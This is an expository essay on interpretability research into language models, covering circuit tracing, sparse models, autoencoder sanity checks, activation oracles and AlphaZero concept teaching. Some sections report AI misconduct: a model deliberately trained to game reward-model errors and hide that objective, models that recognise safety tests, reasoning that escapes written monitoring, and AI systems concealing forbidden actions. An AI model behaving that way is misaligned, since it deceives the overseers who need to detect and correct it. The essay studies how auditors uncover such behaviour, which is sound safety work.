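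The exact path relies on what the researchers call lookup table features, such as the one for 6 and 9. The model has in effect memorised the sums of single digits, as schoolchildren do. Ameisen and colleagues explain that it needs this extra step because a feature adds one contribution from each number and activates if the total is above a threshold. Suppose a single feature activated for every sum equal to 5, including 1 + 4 and 2 + 3. Those two totals use the same four contributions as the totals for 1 + 3 and 2 + 4, paired differently. If the first two totals are both above the threshold, at least one of the others must be too, so the feature would also respond to a sum of 4 or 6. The model therefore has to detect particular combinations first and merge them afterwards.

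The team tested the paths by reversing the sign of some features. When they reversed the "ends in 6" features, the exact path failed, the approximate path stayed mostly intact, and the model confidently answered 98. The tens digit was still right, and 8 is the last digit of 9 + 9. That pattern did not hold when they reversed the "ends in 9" features, which gave 91 rather than the 92 that 6 + 6 would suggest. Ameisen and colleagues warn against reading much into such details.

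The lookup feature for 6 and 9 is also active in text that doesn't look like arithmetic. In one example, the model has to predict the year in a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The journal was founded in 1960, so the year is 1959 + 36, or 1995. When the researchers replaced this lookup feature with the one for 9 and 9, the prediction changed to 1998. The circuit evidently does more than recall memorised responses to sums written with a plus sign.

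When the researchers asked Haiku how it had got 95, it said it had added the ones, carried the 1 and added the tens. They traced how it had produced 95 in that conversation and found the same features as before. Lindsey and colleagues think the model learned to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training data but learned to add through the updates to its weights, so the two need not match. Asking a model how it works is therefore a poor substitute for looking inside it, even when its answer is clear and sounds sensible.

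The traced account may not be the best one either. Other researchers have found evidence that language models represent numbers along a helix and add them by trigonometry, much like the dials in the modular addition network. *The Circuits Research Landscape* (2025), by Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues from five organisations, reports that attribution graphs don't seem to recover the helix. Transcoders can "shatter" such shapes because their training rewards them for preserving information but not geometry, so one smooth curve may come out as a long list of special cases. The paper compares the graphs to execution traces, which show how the model computed one sum but not directly how it adds any two numbers. Some of the lookup tables might therefore come from the method, and a shorter account may exist even when the graph is long.

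### Planning a rhyme

Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) reports that Haiku looks for a rhyme before it reaches the end of a line, even though it produces text one token at a time. The researchers had set out to show that it did not. Given a first line ending in "grab it", the model activated features for "rabbit" and "habit" at the line break, before it had written any of the second line. It then wrote a line ending in "rabbit".

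When the team suppressed the "rabbit" features there, the model wrote a different line, ending in "habit". When they added features for "rabbit" or "green" in 25 other poems, the new line ended with that word 70 percent of the time. The features also influenced earlier words in the line, so they did more than predict its ending. But Lindsey and colleagues found features for a planned word in only about half of the poems they examined. The transcoder may have missed the others, or the model may not always plan.

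### What the graphs leave out

Lindsey and colleagues report that attribution graphs gave them "satisfying insight" for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They chose their published examples from these successes, and say that even in those examples they found only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. The one-quarter figure covers prompts the team chose, and many of the examples they describe are a single sentence, so it doesn't estimate how often the method would work in ordinary use.

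The work is also slow. Anthropic said that it took a few hours of human effort to understand the circuits for a prompt of only tens of words. Each graph covers the choice of one output token, but a model working through a hard problem may write thousands. At three hours per graph, understanding a separate graph for each of 1,000 tokens would take about a year and a half of full-time work. Anthropic suggested that better methods and AI assistance might help.

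A more basic gap is that the graphs take attention as given. Ameisen and colleagues show the problem with a text that mentions Aunt Sally and later breaks off after the word "Aunt". The graph shows that the model predicts "Sally" because "Sally" appeared earlier. It doesn't show the interesting part, why the model drew on that word, which researchers had already explained with induction heads. Similarly, for a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended, the graph traces the answer "B" back to option B without showing how the model identified 1945 as correct.

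Attention depends on pairs of features, one at the token that receives information and one at the token that supplies it. With about 235 active features at each token, any two tokens could have some 55,000 pairs to consider. Researchers have since proposed a version of the method that accounts for attention, but *The Circuits Research Landscape* noted that nobody had yet reproduced it on open models.

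Error nodes can also hide the crucial step. When someone asked Haiku for malicious software in deliberately scrambled text, the model refused, but nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so the team couldn't trace what triggered the refusal. The graphs also omit inactive features, which can matter. For example, Haiku has features for being unable to answer that are on by default, and familiar names suppress them. To find these features, the researchers had to compare a question about the basketball player Michael Jordan with one about an invented Michael Batkin.

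Interventions don't fully make up for these gaps. Ameisen and colleagues made the same changes to the copy and the original and compared the effects. These were fairly similar one layer later but differed more in later layers. The team usually altered whole groups of features at once and checked only whether the effects went in the expected direction. A graph can pass such a test even if many of its individual connections are wrong.

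Lindsey and colleagues' most discouraging finding for human understanding is that the model's mechanisms can apparently be described faithfully only by an "overwhelmingly large causal graph", even for fairly simple prompts. Some of that size comes from the transcoder rather than the model, so the size alone doesn't establish claim 2, that no short description exists. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Haiku completes with "during" and found no feature that was active on all of them, because the transcoder had divided the job among more specific features. Larger transcoders divided it further. Nobody knows how much of the graph would remain with a better set of features.

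Other groups have at least confirmed that the method works outside Anthropic. The company released its tools in 2025 (*Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools*), and researchers soon found that Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model, also gets from Dallas to Austin through Texas. *The Circuits Research Landscape* describes the results as generally sensible, with some missing and uninterpretable pieces. For example, when Goodfire examined how GPT-2 picks a larger number, it found a feature that promotes even answers when the input is odd, which doesn't seem to help with the task.

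### Tracing in 2026

Some newer methods try to recover intermediate steps without mapping every connection. In 2026 Anthropic introduced the J-lens, which reads out the concepts a model represents at its middle layers. It is named after the Jacobian, a table showing how much each output of a calculation would change if each input changed slightly. The J-lens averages these tables over many token positions, but some positions give noisy values that distort the average. In *Circuits Updates*, Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) describe the J++ lens, which groups similar activations and largely discards the groups that give poor readings. In their tests, it revealed the intermediate results a model uses in its reasoning more reliably than the J-lens did.

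For the Dallas prompt, such a lens might show "Texas" at a middle layer without showing what caused it or what it affects. An attribution graph aims to show both, but a lens can be used on many tokens without hours of work on each one.

*Towards Long-Horizon Interpretability* (2026) presents FlashTrace, a method for identifying which parts of a prompt mattered to a model's answer. Earlier methods became extremely slow when the model wrote out long reasoning before answering, and they tended to attribute the answer to that reasoning instead of the prompt. FlashTrace is designed to avoid both problems. It could show which sentence of a contract led a model to its conclusion, but not the computation that connected them.

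### Networks trained to have few connections

All this work tries to untangle a model that has already been trained. In November 2025, Leo Gao, Achyuta Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI tried training a model that would be less tangled from the start. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* describes small language models trained on computer code in the usual way, except that after each update the team set all but the largest weights to zero. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in a thousand was not zero, so each neuron had few connections, none of them chosen by a person.

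The team then wrote 20 simple tasks and looked for the smallest part of the model that could still do each one. In one task, the model had to close quoted text with the same kind of quotation mark, single or double, that had opened it. In an early layer, one neuron responds to any quotation mark, and another distinguishes double from single. Later, an attention head uses the first neuron's signal to find the opening mark and copies the second neuron's signal from it to produce the matching mark. The model can do the task with only this circuit intact, and fails without it.

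On average, the circuits in the sparse models were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models that predicted text equally well. But a sparse model took between 100 and 1,000 times as much computation as an ordinary model of the same ability, partly because current chips handle scattered weights inefficiently. Adding more zero weights to a model improved the trade-off between ability and readability, but the team had trouble keeping models readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights, and the largest commercial models have many thousands of times that number.

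The sparse models were "grown" just as much as any others, and their designers knew no more in advance about what training would put into them. Yet people can read some of their circuits almost like a wiring diagram. Much of the opacity of ordinary networks must therefore come from letting every neuron connect to thousands of others, which isn't necessary for learning. But the drawback of sparsity fits Wolfram's view that understandable networks would be less powerful. A sparse model might also become hard to read once it had learned as much as a commercial one. The team reported early results from using sparse models to explain ordinary ones, so that the ordinary ones wouldn't have to be replaced.

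### Two laboratories change their aims

Researchers at the companies that build the largest models have become less interested in explaining them completely. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025), Neel Nanda and seven colleagues at Google DeepMind announced that their team had moved away from "ambitious reverse-engineering" over the previous year. The team now chooses problems that suit its skills and bear directly on whether very capable AI turns out well, and it measures progress on test tasks where a method can visibly fail. Nanda and his colleagues urged more researchers who share their goals to do the same.

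Their main example was Anthropic's work on Claude Sonnet 4.5. A language model that recognises a safety test may behave better than it would in real use. Jack Lindsey's team countered this by steering, which means adding a chosen pattern to the model's activations or subtracting it from them. According to the summary of Nanda's talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, simple steering worked better here than complex methods. Nanda concluded that researchers should test their ideas on concrete tasks related to safety instead of pursuing complete understanding.

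This is a good reason for a team to change what it works on, since it makes sense to use a method that solves an urgent problem with little effort. It gives much less reason to think that complete understanding is impossible. Being able to steer a model doesn't prove that it can't be explained, just as an effective drug doesn't prove that a disease has no discoverable cause.

Anthropic's team went in the same direction. Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team's main aim had historically been to understand the mechanisms of neural networks fully. By December 2026 it was prioritizing research likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Full understanding had proved difficult, while newer tools that translate a model's activations into text were already useful for monitoring, though not yet reliable enough to be the main safeguard.

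Lindsey's other reasons come from developments outside interpretability. Newer models can do more of their reasoning without writing it down. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better at this than earlier Claude models, and OpenAI has reported that the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. AI systems, including Claude, have also attacked real computer systems and tried to conceal forbidden actions. Investigators want to know what led to this, and a partial explanation now may be more useful to them than a full one in ten years.

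Gao disagreed with the change. He replied to the Google DeepMind post the same month with *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, arguing that the field was making real progress towards simple, faithful circuits and pointing to the sparse models. He compared full understanding to a debugger, which shows a programmer directly what a program is doing. Without one, the programmer has to run many experiments and guess from the results. This matters most when two very different explanations predict the same behaviour, such as that a model is honest or that it only behaves honestly while people are watching. Complete understanding would therefore be valuable, but the evidence that it is achievable comes from much smaller models.

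Cammarata's essay on neurons gave the ambitious camp new hope in October 2026. Zvi Mowshowitz's *I Can See Everything* quotes an observer who noticed that OpenAI staff from outside the field were hailing the essay as a historic event, while interpretability researchers, including Gao, thought it was fine. In 2025, Ameisen and colleagues had found that transcoder features did better than neurons on all their measures. They kept only strongly active neurons for the comparison, much as Cammarata does, so he still has to show that neurons can produce clearer traces of whole computations.

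*Reverse engineering*, a page in an online survey of AI safety research, estimates that the equivalent of 100 to 200 people still work full-time on the ambitious goal. Their failure so far is stronger evidence that it can't be done than it would have been a few years ago, when there were fewer researchers and no tools for tracing circuits in a commercial model. But the effort is small, and people are still trying to fix known defects in the tools.

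Google DeepMind's team judged another approach more promising, and Anthropic's team found the goal difficult and other needs more pressing. Both statements concern claim 1, that the models are unexplained so far, and give some support to the view that finding an explanation will be very hard. Neither laboratory has said that a complete explanation is impossible, and a team with proof of that would not have needed to weigh its skills or the urgency of other problems.

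Hyperdimensional quotes Chris Olah's remark that a large part of what is in neural networks may be "effectively unobservable dark matter". That is a version of claim 3, that no feasible search would find the explanation, though Olah offers it only as a possibility. According to an article reposted by the Lifeboat Foundation, the weights of a model with 200 billion parameters, printed in 14-point type, would cover about 46 square miles. In the same article, Dan Mossing of OpenAI says that nobody can ever fully grasp such a model "in a human brain". His remark is most convincing as a point about taking in the whole model at once, though it sounds like claim 4, that humans could not grasp an explanation if they had one. Mossing also helped train the sparse models so that people could understand them one circuit at a time.

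## Testing the methods where the answer is known

Nobody has fully explained a large language model. The models may be too hard to understand, or the methods for studying them may be inadequate. One way to find out is to try the methods on a system people already understand. If the methods fail on that system, their failure on other systems is poor evidence that those systems are incomprehensible.

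### Neuroscience on a microchip

*Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (Jonas and Kording, 2017) tested the methods neuroscientists use on brains on a chip whose workings were already known. The chip was the MOS 6502, the processor in the Apple I and, in almost identical form, in Atari's early games console. A small team designed it in the 1970s, and students still learn how such chips work. The chip fetches an instruction from memory and decodes it, which switches on the parts the instruction needs, such as the adder. Another team had used microscope photographs of the chip to map 3,510 transistors, the electronic switches that do the computing, and their connections.

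Jonas and Kording simulated the chip as it started up three games, Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, which they treated as the equivalent of an animal's behaviours. They could record every switch and wire at every moment and change whatever they liked. Anyone who owns a neural network has this kind of access to it, whereas neuroscientists have nothing like it for a brain.

One standard method is to damage part of a brain and see what the animal can no longer do. Jonas and Kording jammed each transistor on, one at a time, and checked whether each game still drew its first picture. The damage made no difference to any game for 1,565 transistors and stopped all three games for 1,560. It stopped only one game for another 186, so by the usual reasoning some of these would be "Donkey Kong transistors".

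A transistor whose removal stops only one video game isn't specific to that game. It belongs to a simple circuit, such as an adder, that any program might use. Similarly, a typewriter without its K key can't type "Donkey Kong" but can still type "Space Invaders" and "Pitfall", even though the key has no special connection to Donkey Kong.

The other methods gave similarly misleading results. The switching rates of some transistors closely tracked the brightness of the last dot on the screen, although those transistors had no direct role in setting it. An analysis of the wiring sorted the transistors into several types, but the chip physically has only one. A method for tracing information flow between regions got some connections right and missed others. Another method picked out the chip's clock signal, which is real but explains little about how the chip computes.

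This result shows that a failed analysis doesn't prove a system is impossible to understand. The data were perfect and the methods were standard, but the methods still failed on a system that undergraduates understand. Jonas and Kording blamed the approach, and thought they would have done better if the chip had repeated a single operation or if they had known to look for adders. Nanda's team had both advantages, because the modular addition network did only one task and used trigonometry they already knew.

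Engineers built the chip out of modules, so it had a simple explanation to find, and the experiment doesn't show that neural networks are understandable too. Jonas and Kording even suggest that, because trained networks are hard to understand, the brain may be too if it learns in a similar way. Their own results are a good reason to be careful with that suggestion.

### Plausible features in random networks

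Methods can also fail by producing convincing explanations where there is little to explain. Heap, Lawson and colleagues tested this in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) on sparse autoencoders, the networks that build dictionaries of features. They used language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion weights, and copies of those models with random weights.

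Another language model wrote a description of each feature, then used it to judge whether the right words in a passage had been marked as activating the feature. In the largest model, the descriptions for random networks did about as well as those for the trained one. The autoencoders also rebuilt the activations of random and trained networks with broadly similar accuracy. In the smallest model, the descriptions for random networks scored noticeably lower than those for the trained one.

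The scoring method can produce low scores. When the team replaced each word of the input with new random numbers every time it occurred, the descriptions did little better than chance. In the random networks, by contrast, a given word always enters as the same numbers, and the random weights transform those numbers the same way each time. That may be enough for an autoencoder to detect the word several layers later.

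One measure, the number of different words that activate a feature, did separate the trained networks from the random ones. Features in the trained networks responded to a wider range of words in later layers, while most features in the random networks responded to only one word or a few even there. A feature in the middle of one untrained network responded to "trainers" whether the text was about tennis coaches, medical equipment or running shoes.

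Heap and colleagues suggest two possible reasons for the similar scores. Language may already have the structure that autoencoders look for, since any passage involves only a few of all possible words and topics, and random weights may preserve that structure. Or random networks may add to it. Small experiments gave some support to both ideas, and the team left the question open. They don't rule out that autoencoders find something extra in trained networks, but they say a good average score can't show this. The label "trainers" is correct, but it would be a mistake to conclude from it that training had put an interesting concept in the network.

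A stricter test is to use artificial activations built from known features. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) made each activation, a list of 100 numbers, by combining about 20 patterns from a set of 3,200. Some patterns appeared far more often than others, as in real networks. Four types of autoencoder each accounted for about 71 percent of the variance in the activations, which would normally look respectable. But three of them recovered only 7 to 9 percent of the patterns, almost all of them common ones, and the fourth recovered 43 percent.

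In an easier version of the test, with all the patterns equally common, the best type of tool recovered 99.9 percent of them. A closely related type recovered three out of 3,200. A researcher with only the second tool might have concluded that the data contained almost nothing readable, even though a small change to the tool would have revealed nearly all the patterns.

Korznikov and colleagues also trained autoencoders on real language models while holding some of the autoencoders' parts at or near random values. These scored almost as well as ordinary autoencoders, with 0.87 against 0.90 for how well descriptions fitted the features and 0.73 against 0.72 for making targeted changes to a model. In one version, each of the autoencoder's patterns had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting direction, so it could still reach a similarity of about 0.6 with some unrelated,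 meaningful direction (0.8² + 0.6² = 1). That is a high similarity in a space with thousands of dimensions, where random directions hardly overlap. The scores are still a poor guide to whether a dictionary is right, but the autoencoders in this version may have learned more than the word "random" suggests.

### Autoencoders against simple probes

If a dictionary contains a model's concepts, it should help with practical tasks. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) tested this with probes, simple classifiers that learn from labelled examples to detect a property from a model's activations. For each of 113 tasks, such as telling whether a headline had appeared on a front page, they trained some probes on the raw activations and others on autoencoder features.

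The team expected features to help most when labelled examples were few, unbalanced, sometimes wrong or unlike the cases in the final test. To keep the comparison fair, they usually chose the best method for each task on one set of data and measured its accuracy on another. They then checked whether including autoencoder probes among the options improved the results. With plenty of good data, they chose an autoencoder probe for 14 of the 113 tasks, and including the probes slightly lowered average performance. With few or unbalanced examples, the probes gave no meaningful improvement. When some labels were wrong or the test cases were unfamiliar, the team compared the two kinds of probe directly, and a standard probe did better on average.

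The readable labels did help explain one failure. A probe had learned to detect the phrase "living room" in English sentences but did worse when the team changed the language. The probe relied on eight features, including one for materials used in scientific experiments. Keeping only the feature for living rooms improved the results a little.

Kantamneni and colleagues say that autoencoders may still be useful for other tasks. The 2026 comparison with partly random autoencoders is consistent with their results, since ordinary autoencoders scored only 0.72 on a similar test, against 0.69 for the partly random ones. But a probe needs labelled examples, so it can only find what somebody has thought to look for. Losing to probes suggests that the autoencoders' dictionaries are poor, but it is weaker evidence about whether they can find something unexpected, which is what an investigator needs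 when nobody knows what is wrong with a model.

### Looking for a planted motive

Anthropic tested that in *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025) by training a model to have a secret objective. The objective was based on reward models, which are AI systems that imitate human judgement to score another model's answers during training. The researchers invented 52 errors that reward models might make, such as giving high scores to any recipe that contains chocolate. They trained Claude 3.5 Haiku on documents describing all 52 errors, then trained it to exploit 47 of them.

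The model also exploited the other five. The only thing these behaviours have in common is that the model had learned that reward models score them highly, so the researchers were confident that it was pursuing high scores. They also trained it never to reveal this.

Four teams then investigated the model, knowing that something was wrong but not what. The three teams that could search the training data found the answer, and the fourth, which had no access to the data, failed. On the fastest team, one researcher found it in 90 minutes. That researcher gave the model a prompt about an AI with "potentially concerning behaviors" and looked through the features that became active until one led to the documents about reward models.

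The researchers found the documents just as well by using the same prompt to search the training data for passages with a similar meaning, although the features had at first seemed to offer a way to extract knowledge that the model was hiding. The features did better than the search on the harder question of why the model had put chocolate in an omelette. Searching the data with the recipe only turned up more recipes, but the features active while the model wrote the recipe included some about errors in reward models. By switching these features on and off, the researchers showed that they caused the model to add chocolate.

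Anthropic warns against drawing strong conclusions from four teams and notes that a real problem may not have a small set of documents that fully reveals it. It is also unclear whether the team without data failed because the motive couldn't be read from the model itself or because the team lacked the right tool.

### Turning activations into text

A later tool did sometimes find the motive without the data. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes a system made from two copies of the model under study, trained for opposite jobs. The verbalizer receives the activations at one token and writes a few short paragraphs about them. The reconstructor is trained to reproduce the activations from those paragraphs alone. Training favours paragraphs that lead to accurate reconstructions, so nobody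 has to supply correct descriptions as examples.

The measure of success is

score = 1 − (average squared error) / (average squared distance of the activations from their mean).

If always guessing the mean gave an error of 10 and the reconstructions gave an error of 3, the score would be 0.7. The tools the team tested scored between 0.6 and 0.8.

Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes an audit of a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku with the same planted motive, this time by an AI agent. Agents with the new tool uncovered the motive in 12 to 15 percent of attempts without seeing the training data. Without the tool, they succeeded less than 3 percent of the time, even when they had other interpretability tools. Sparse autoencoders didn't reliably help in any of the conditions tested. In a typical success, the agent got the model to add chocolate to a recipe and then read descriptions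 of the model's activations that mentioned known errors in reward models.

So one set of tools sometimes revealed a motive that had seemed out of reach with another. The two audits used different auditors, so their success rates aren't directly comparable. The result also depended on which layer the tool was trained on. A version trained on a later layer often mentioned particular errors, such as the one about chocolate, but not the idea of reward models that connected them. The verbalizer started as a copy of the altered model, so its weights already held traces of the planted documents. An auditor of a real model could have the same advantage.

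A good reconstruction doesn't guarantee a good explanation. If the verbalizer wrote "purple" for everything medical and "green" for everything legal, the reconstructor would learn the code, and the score could be excellent while the text misled readers. Something like this happened in some early runs, where the text turned to gibberish as the reconstructions kept improving. The team fixed this by first training both copies on ordinary summaries. To check for a remaining code, they reworded the descriptions, shuffled them and translated them into French. The reconstructions got only slightly worse, so most of the useful information seems to be in the plain meaning.

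The plain meaning of the verbalizer's output can still be false. Given a text about Korean historical records, the verbalizer named a source that wasn't in the text. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found false claims at a substantial rate, which stayed roughly flat during training. A wrong detail on the right subject can still help the reconstructor, so the score doesn't reliably penalise it. Deleting true claims harmed the reconstructions more on average than deleting false ones, but the difference was too noisy to show whether any single claim was true.

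Readers can check claims about the text against the text itself, but they can't check claims about what the model was thinking this way. Anthropic therefore looks for recurring themes and tries to confirm them by other means. One way is to edit a description, nudge the model's activations to match, and see whether its output changes accordingly. When the team replaced "rabbit" with "mouse" in the description of a planned rhyme, the poem ended in "mouse" or "house" about half the time.

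Another problem is that the verbalizer is itself a large neural network that nobody has explained. It might infer plausible details that the activations don't contain. It also describes what a model represents at one point, not how the model got there, so even a perfect description would leave out the kind of algorithm that the studies of modular addition found.

### Asking questions about activations

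Activation oracles, a related tool, are language models that take another model's activations as input and answer questions about them in ordinary language. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, trained copies of language models to do this. The training examples included questions about the instructions a chatbot had received, yes-or-no questions about a text, and exercises in predicting the words before or after a passage.

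One test used 20 models, each trained to give hints about a secret word, such as "moon", without saying it. The oracle identified the word 21 percent of the time, against 4 percent for the best earlier method that looked inside the model. On a test with hidden instructions in code, it scored 59 percent against 52. Methods that only prompt the model were still competitive, though the oracle matched or beat them on two of the three tests that involved secrets.

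*Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) notes that an oracle can reconstruct the surrounding text and answer from that, without reading anything deeper in the activations, which makes its performance hard to evaluate. Karvonen and colleagues tried to rule this out by teaching models facts about 100 invented people and then giving them only a name. Nothing in the prompt revealed the person's favourite food, so the oracle had to get it from the activations. With open models, the oracle was right about 14 percent of the time, compared with about 5 percent for a copy without the special training. With Claude 3.5 Haiku, it was right 35 percent of the time. The open models themselves answered over 80 percent of such questions correctly, so either the oracle missed a lot or the facts weren't yet in the activations it read.

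Oracles also tend to answer whether or not there is good evidence for the answer. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (2026) cites a test on safety tasks in which about half of the free-text answers were too generic to check. In Fraser-Taliente's experiments, rewording a question changed the scores by about 10 percent. When asked about a conversation on bypassing electronic locks, one of the oracles in those experiments made up a story about a memorable brand name. A question can also suggest its own answer, which isn't a problem for verbalizers because they aren't given a question.

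*When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) describes blind spots for particular concepts in oracles that were trained further. It distinguishes what the activations represent from what an oracle can put into words. An oracle's failure to mention a concept is therefore weak evidence that the activations don't represent it, just as the neuroscientists' failure to find an adder was weak evidence that the chip had none.

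### From planted facts to unplanted ones

The best evidence that these methods also work on faults nobody planted comes from an early version of Claude Opus 4.6, which sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or another language. For one prompt that mentioned vodka, the verbalizer's descriptions kept referring to Russian well before the model began its answer, and even before the word "vodka" appeared. When the researchers changed "vodka" to "champagne", the model still answered in Russian.

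Researchers guessed that some training examples paired a prompt translated into English with an answer left in the original language. They then searched the training data and found such examples. Barez and colleagues report growing demands for falsifiable interpretability claims, and this guess was falsifiable because the search could have found nothing.

For other properties, such as whether a model believes it is being tested, there is no training file to check. Anthropic reports that the descriptions show signs of the model recognising a test on 26 percent of the problems in a popular coding benchmark, but in fewer than 1 percent of real conversations. To test this measure, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues rewrote the prompts of eleven tests to make them more realistic, and separately steered the model's activations towards or away from the idea of being tested. The measure generally moved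 in the expected direction.

The absolute rate at which the descriptions mention suspicion of a test is less trustworthy. In one test, the model's own answers openly mentioned such suspicion more often than the descriptions did, apparently because the team had sampled only 50 tokens from each long answer. A model built for testing these methods may help. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) describes one and reports asking an activation oracle whether the model believes it is being tested. The question was asked with the two possible answers in both orders, in case the oracle favours whichever comes last.

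Planted tests are easier than real investigations. The extra training usually changes one narrow thing, while ordinary training changes many. The auditors also know that there is something to find, and someone who knows the answer grades their reports. An agent that succeeds in 12 percent of attempts would have about a 92 percent chance of succeeding at least once in 20 independent attempts, but an investigator without the answer would have to work out which of the 20 reports to believe.

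The tests also reveal little about false alarms unless they include models without hidden motives. Suppose an auditor reports a hidden motive for 15 percent of the models that have one and for 5 percent (an invented figure) of those that don't. If half of all models had a hidden motive, 75 percent of the reports would be right. If only one model in a hundred had one, about 3 percent would be right. In either case, it would mean little if the auditor reported no hidden motive. If half the models had one, that result would lower the probability for a particular model only from 50 to about 47 percent.

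Better tools could improve these figures a great deal, and the results so far suggest that the tools are to blame for some failures to explain a model. But planted tests can't settle claim 4, that humans could not grasp an explanation even if somebody gave them one. People already understood the secret words, the invented people's favourite foods and the 52 errors, so a tool that recovers them doesn't show that people could understand a concept that only the machine had learned.

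## Whether people can learn what a machine has learned

Claim 4 is that human minds could not grasp an explanation even if somebody gave them one. Testing this directly requires a machine that has learned something people don't know. Programs that play chess and Go better than any human are good candidates. Researchers can look for ideas that the programs use and people don't, try to teach these ideas to experts, and see whether the experts improve.

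### Cognitive closure and universal explainers

The philosopher Colin McGinn holds that human minds can't grasp some truths, just as a dog can't learn algebra however well it is taught. He calls this limit cognitive closure. His main examples are old philosophical problems, such as how brains produce consciousness and whether we have free will. He thinks these may be unsolved because of how our minds work rather than for lack of research.

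The physicist David Deutsch takes the opposite view in his 2011 book *The Beginning of Infinity*, arguing that humans are universal explainers, able to explain anything that can be explained. People differ in speed and memory, but they can extend both with paper and computers. According to *david deutsch on universal explainers and ai*, he thinks an AI would also be a universal explainer, and so would not differ in kind from a person.

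This argument, like Ayonrinde and Jaburi's optimistic conjecture, relies on a comparison with general-purpose computers. Both have the same weakness, which is that carrying out a computation isn't the same as understanding it. Our inability to name an idea that humans can't think of doesn't support Deutsch either, because we couldn't name one even if there were many.

If a neural network contained concepts closed to humans, which McGinn's view doesn't imply, even the best experts should fail to learn them, however much time and good teaching they had. Deutsch would expect such failures to disappear with more time and better teaching. A failure after a few hours of teaching wouldn't prove McGinn right. A single success would refute the claim that people can never learn what only a machine has learned, but no number of successes could prove Deutsch right.

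### Teaching AlphaZero's concepts to grandmasters

Although AlphaZero learned without human games, *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (2022) found that many human chess concepts could be read from its activations. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) looked for concepts in AlphaZero that people lacked.

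AlphaZero combines a network, which rates positions and suggests moves, with a search that follows possible continuations. For each position, the search produces a best line of play and several worse ones. The team recorded the network's activations along these lines and looked for a list of weights, v, such that

v · (activations on the best line) ≥ v · (activations on a rejected line)

at every step. The dot means multiplying each activation by its weight and adding up the results. Among the lists that met this condition, the team chose the one whose weights had the smallest total size, which tends to leave most of them at zero. Suppose three activations are 2, 1 and 5 on the best line and 2, 3 and 1 on a rejected one. A weight of 1 on the third activation alone gives 5 against 1, so whatever that activation represents may be the reason for AlphaZero's choice.

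To find advanced concepts, the team used only positions where two versions of AlphaZero of different strength disagreed about the best move. They then filtered the candidates twice:

- **Teachability.** The student was an earlier version of AlphaZero that chose the same move as the final version in fewer than 20 percent of the positions illustrating a concept. The team trained it on some of these positions and tested it on others. This stage removed 97.6 percent of the candidates.
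- **Novelty.** The team compared activations for 17,184 positions from AlphaZero's games with activations for as many from human games. They kept a concept only if its weights were easier to rebuild from AlphaZero's games. This removed 27.1 percent of the rest.

Only about 17 in every 1,000 candidates passed both filters.

The pupils were Vladimir Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave, all among the best players in the world. Each first tried four puzzles for each of three or four concepts. They then saw the same puzzles with AlphaZero's preferred continuations, and finally tried new puzzles on the same concepts. Nobody named the concepts or explained them in words. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move. The published scores don't identify the players.

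| Grandmaster | Solved before teaching | Solved after teaching |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Overall, scores rose from 25 to 47 percent. They rose for 8 of the 13 concepts, stayed the same for 3 and fell for 2.

One concept involved provoking a small weakness that matters much later. In one puzzle, the grandmaster moved a bishop straight to a good square. AlphaZero first moved it to a different square, tempting Black to attack it with a pawn, and then retreated it to the square the grandmaster had chosen. The pawn's advance weakened the defences around Black's king. In one continuation, this let White give up the queen for a bishop and a knight, normally a bad trade, and come out ahead. The grandmaster called the bishop move "clever". On the four puzzles testing this concept, the grandmaster solved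 none before the teaching and two afterwards.

Another concept was to prioritize space and active pieces over winning back lost material. The longer 2023 version of the study, *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, describes a grandmaster who found AlphaZero's move in one puzzle on this concept before being taught it, then missed the move in another puzzle afterwards. The team suggests that people give more weight than AlphaZero to factors like the king's safety, and that teaching this concept might require more examples.

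Four players and about a hundred answers are not much evidence. Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept, with a standard error of 0.12, which would make luck a very unlikely explanation. But eight rises, three ties and two falls that add up to 11 puzzles vary too much for a standard error that small. It has to be at least 0.3, which makes luck harder to rule out. The study also had no comparison group of grandmasters who studied other AlphaZero positions. Schut and colleagues acknowledge that the players may simply have learned to look for stranger moves, though they think players this experienced already do.

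It's also debatable whether the grandmasters learned an explanation. They learned from examples, more as a child learns to recognise irony than as a student learns a theorem. They got better at choosing moves, and their comments show that they understood the point of many of those moves, but even the researchers find it hard to say exactly what the puzzles for one concept have in common.

The filters also limit what the study can show. The team kept only concepts that another network could learn from examples, then found that people could learn most of them from examples too. So the study can't rule out unteachable concepts, and it would have missed any concept that the network doesn't represent in this simple, additive way. The 97.6 percent doesn't measure how much of AlphaZero people can't understand, because some candidates probably applied to only one position, and the student may already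 have known others.

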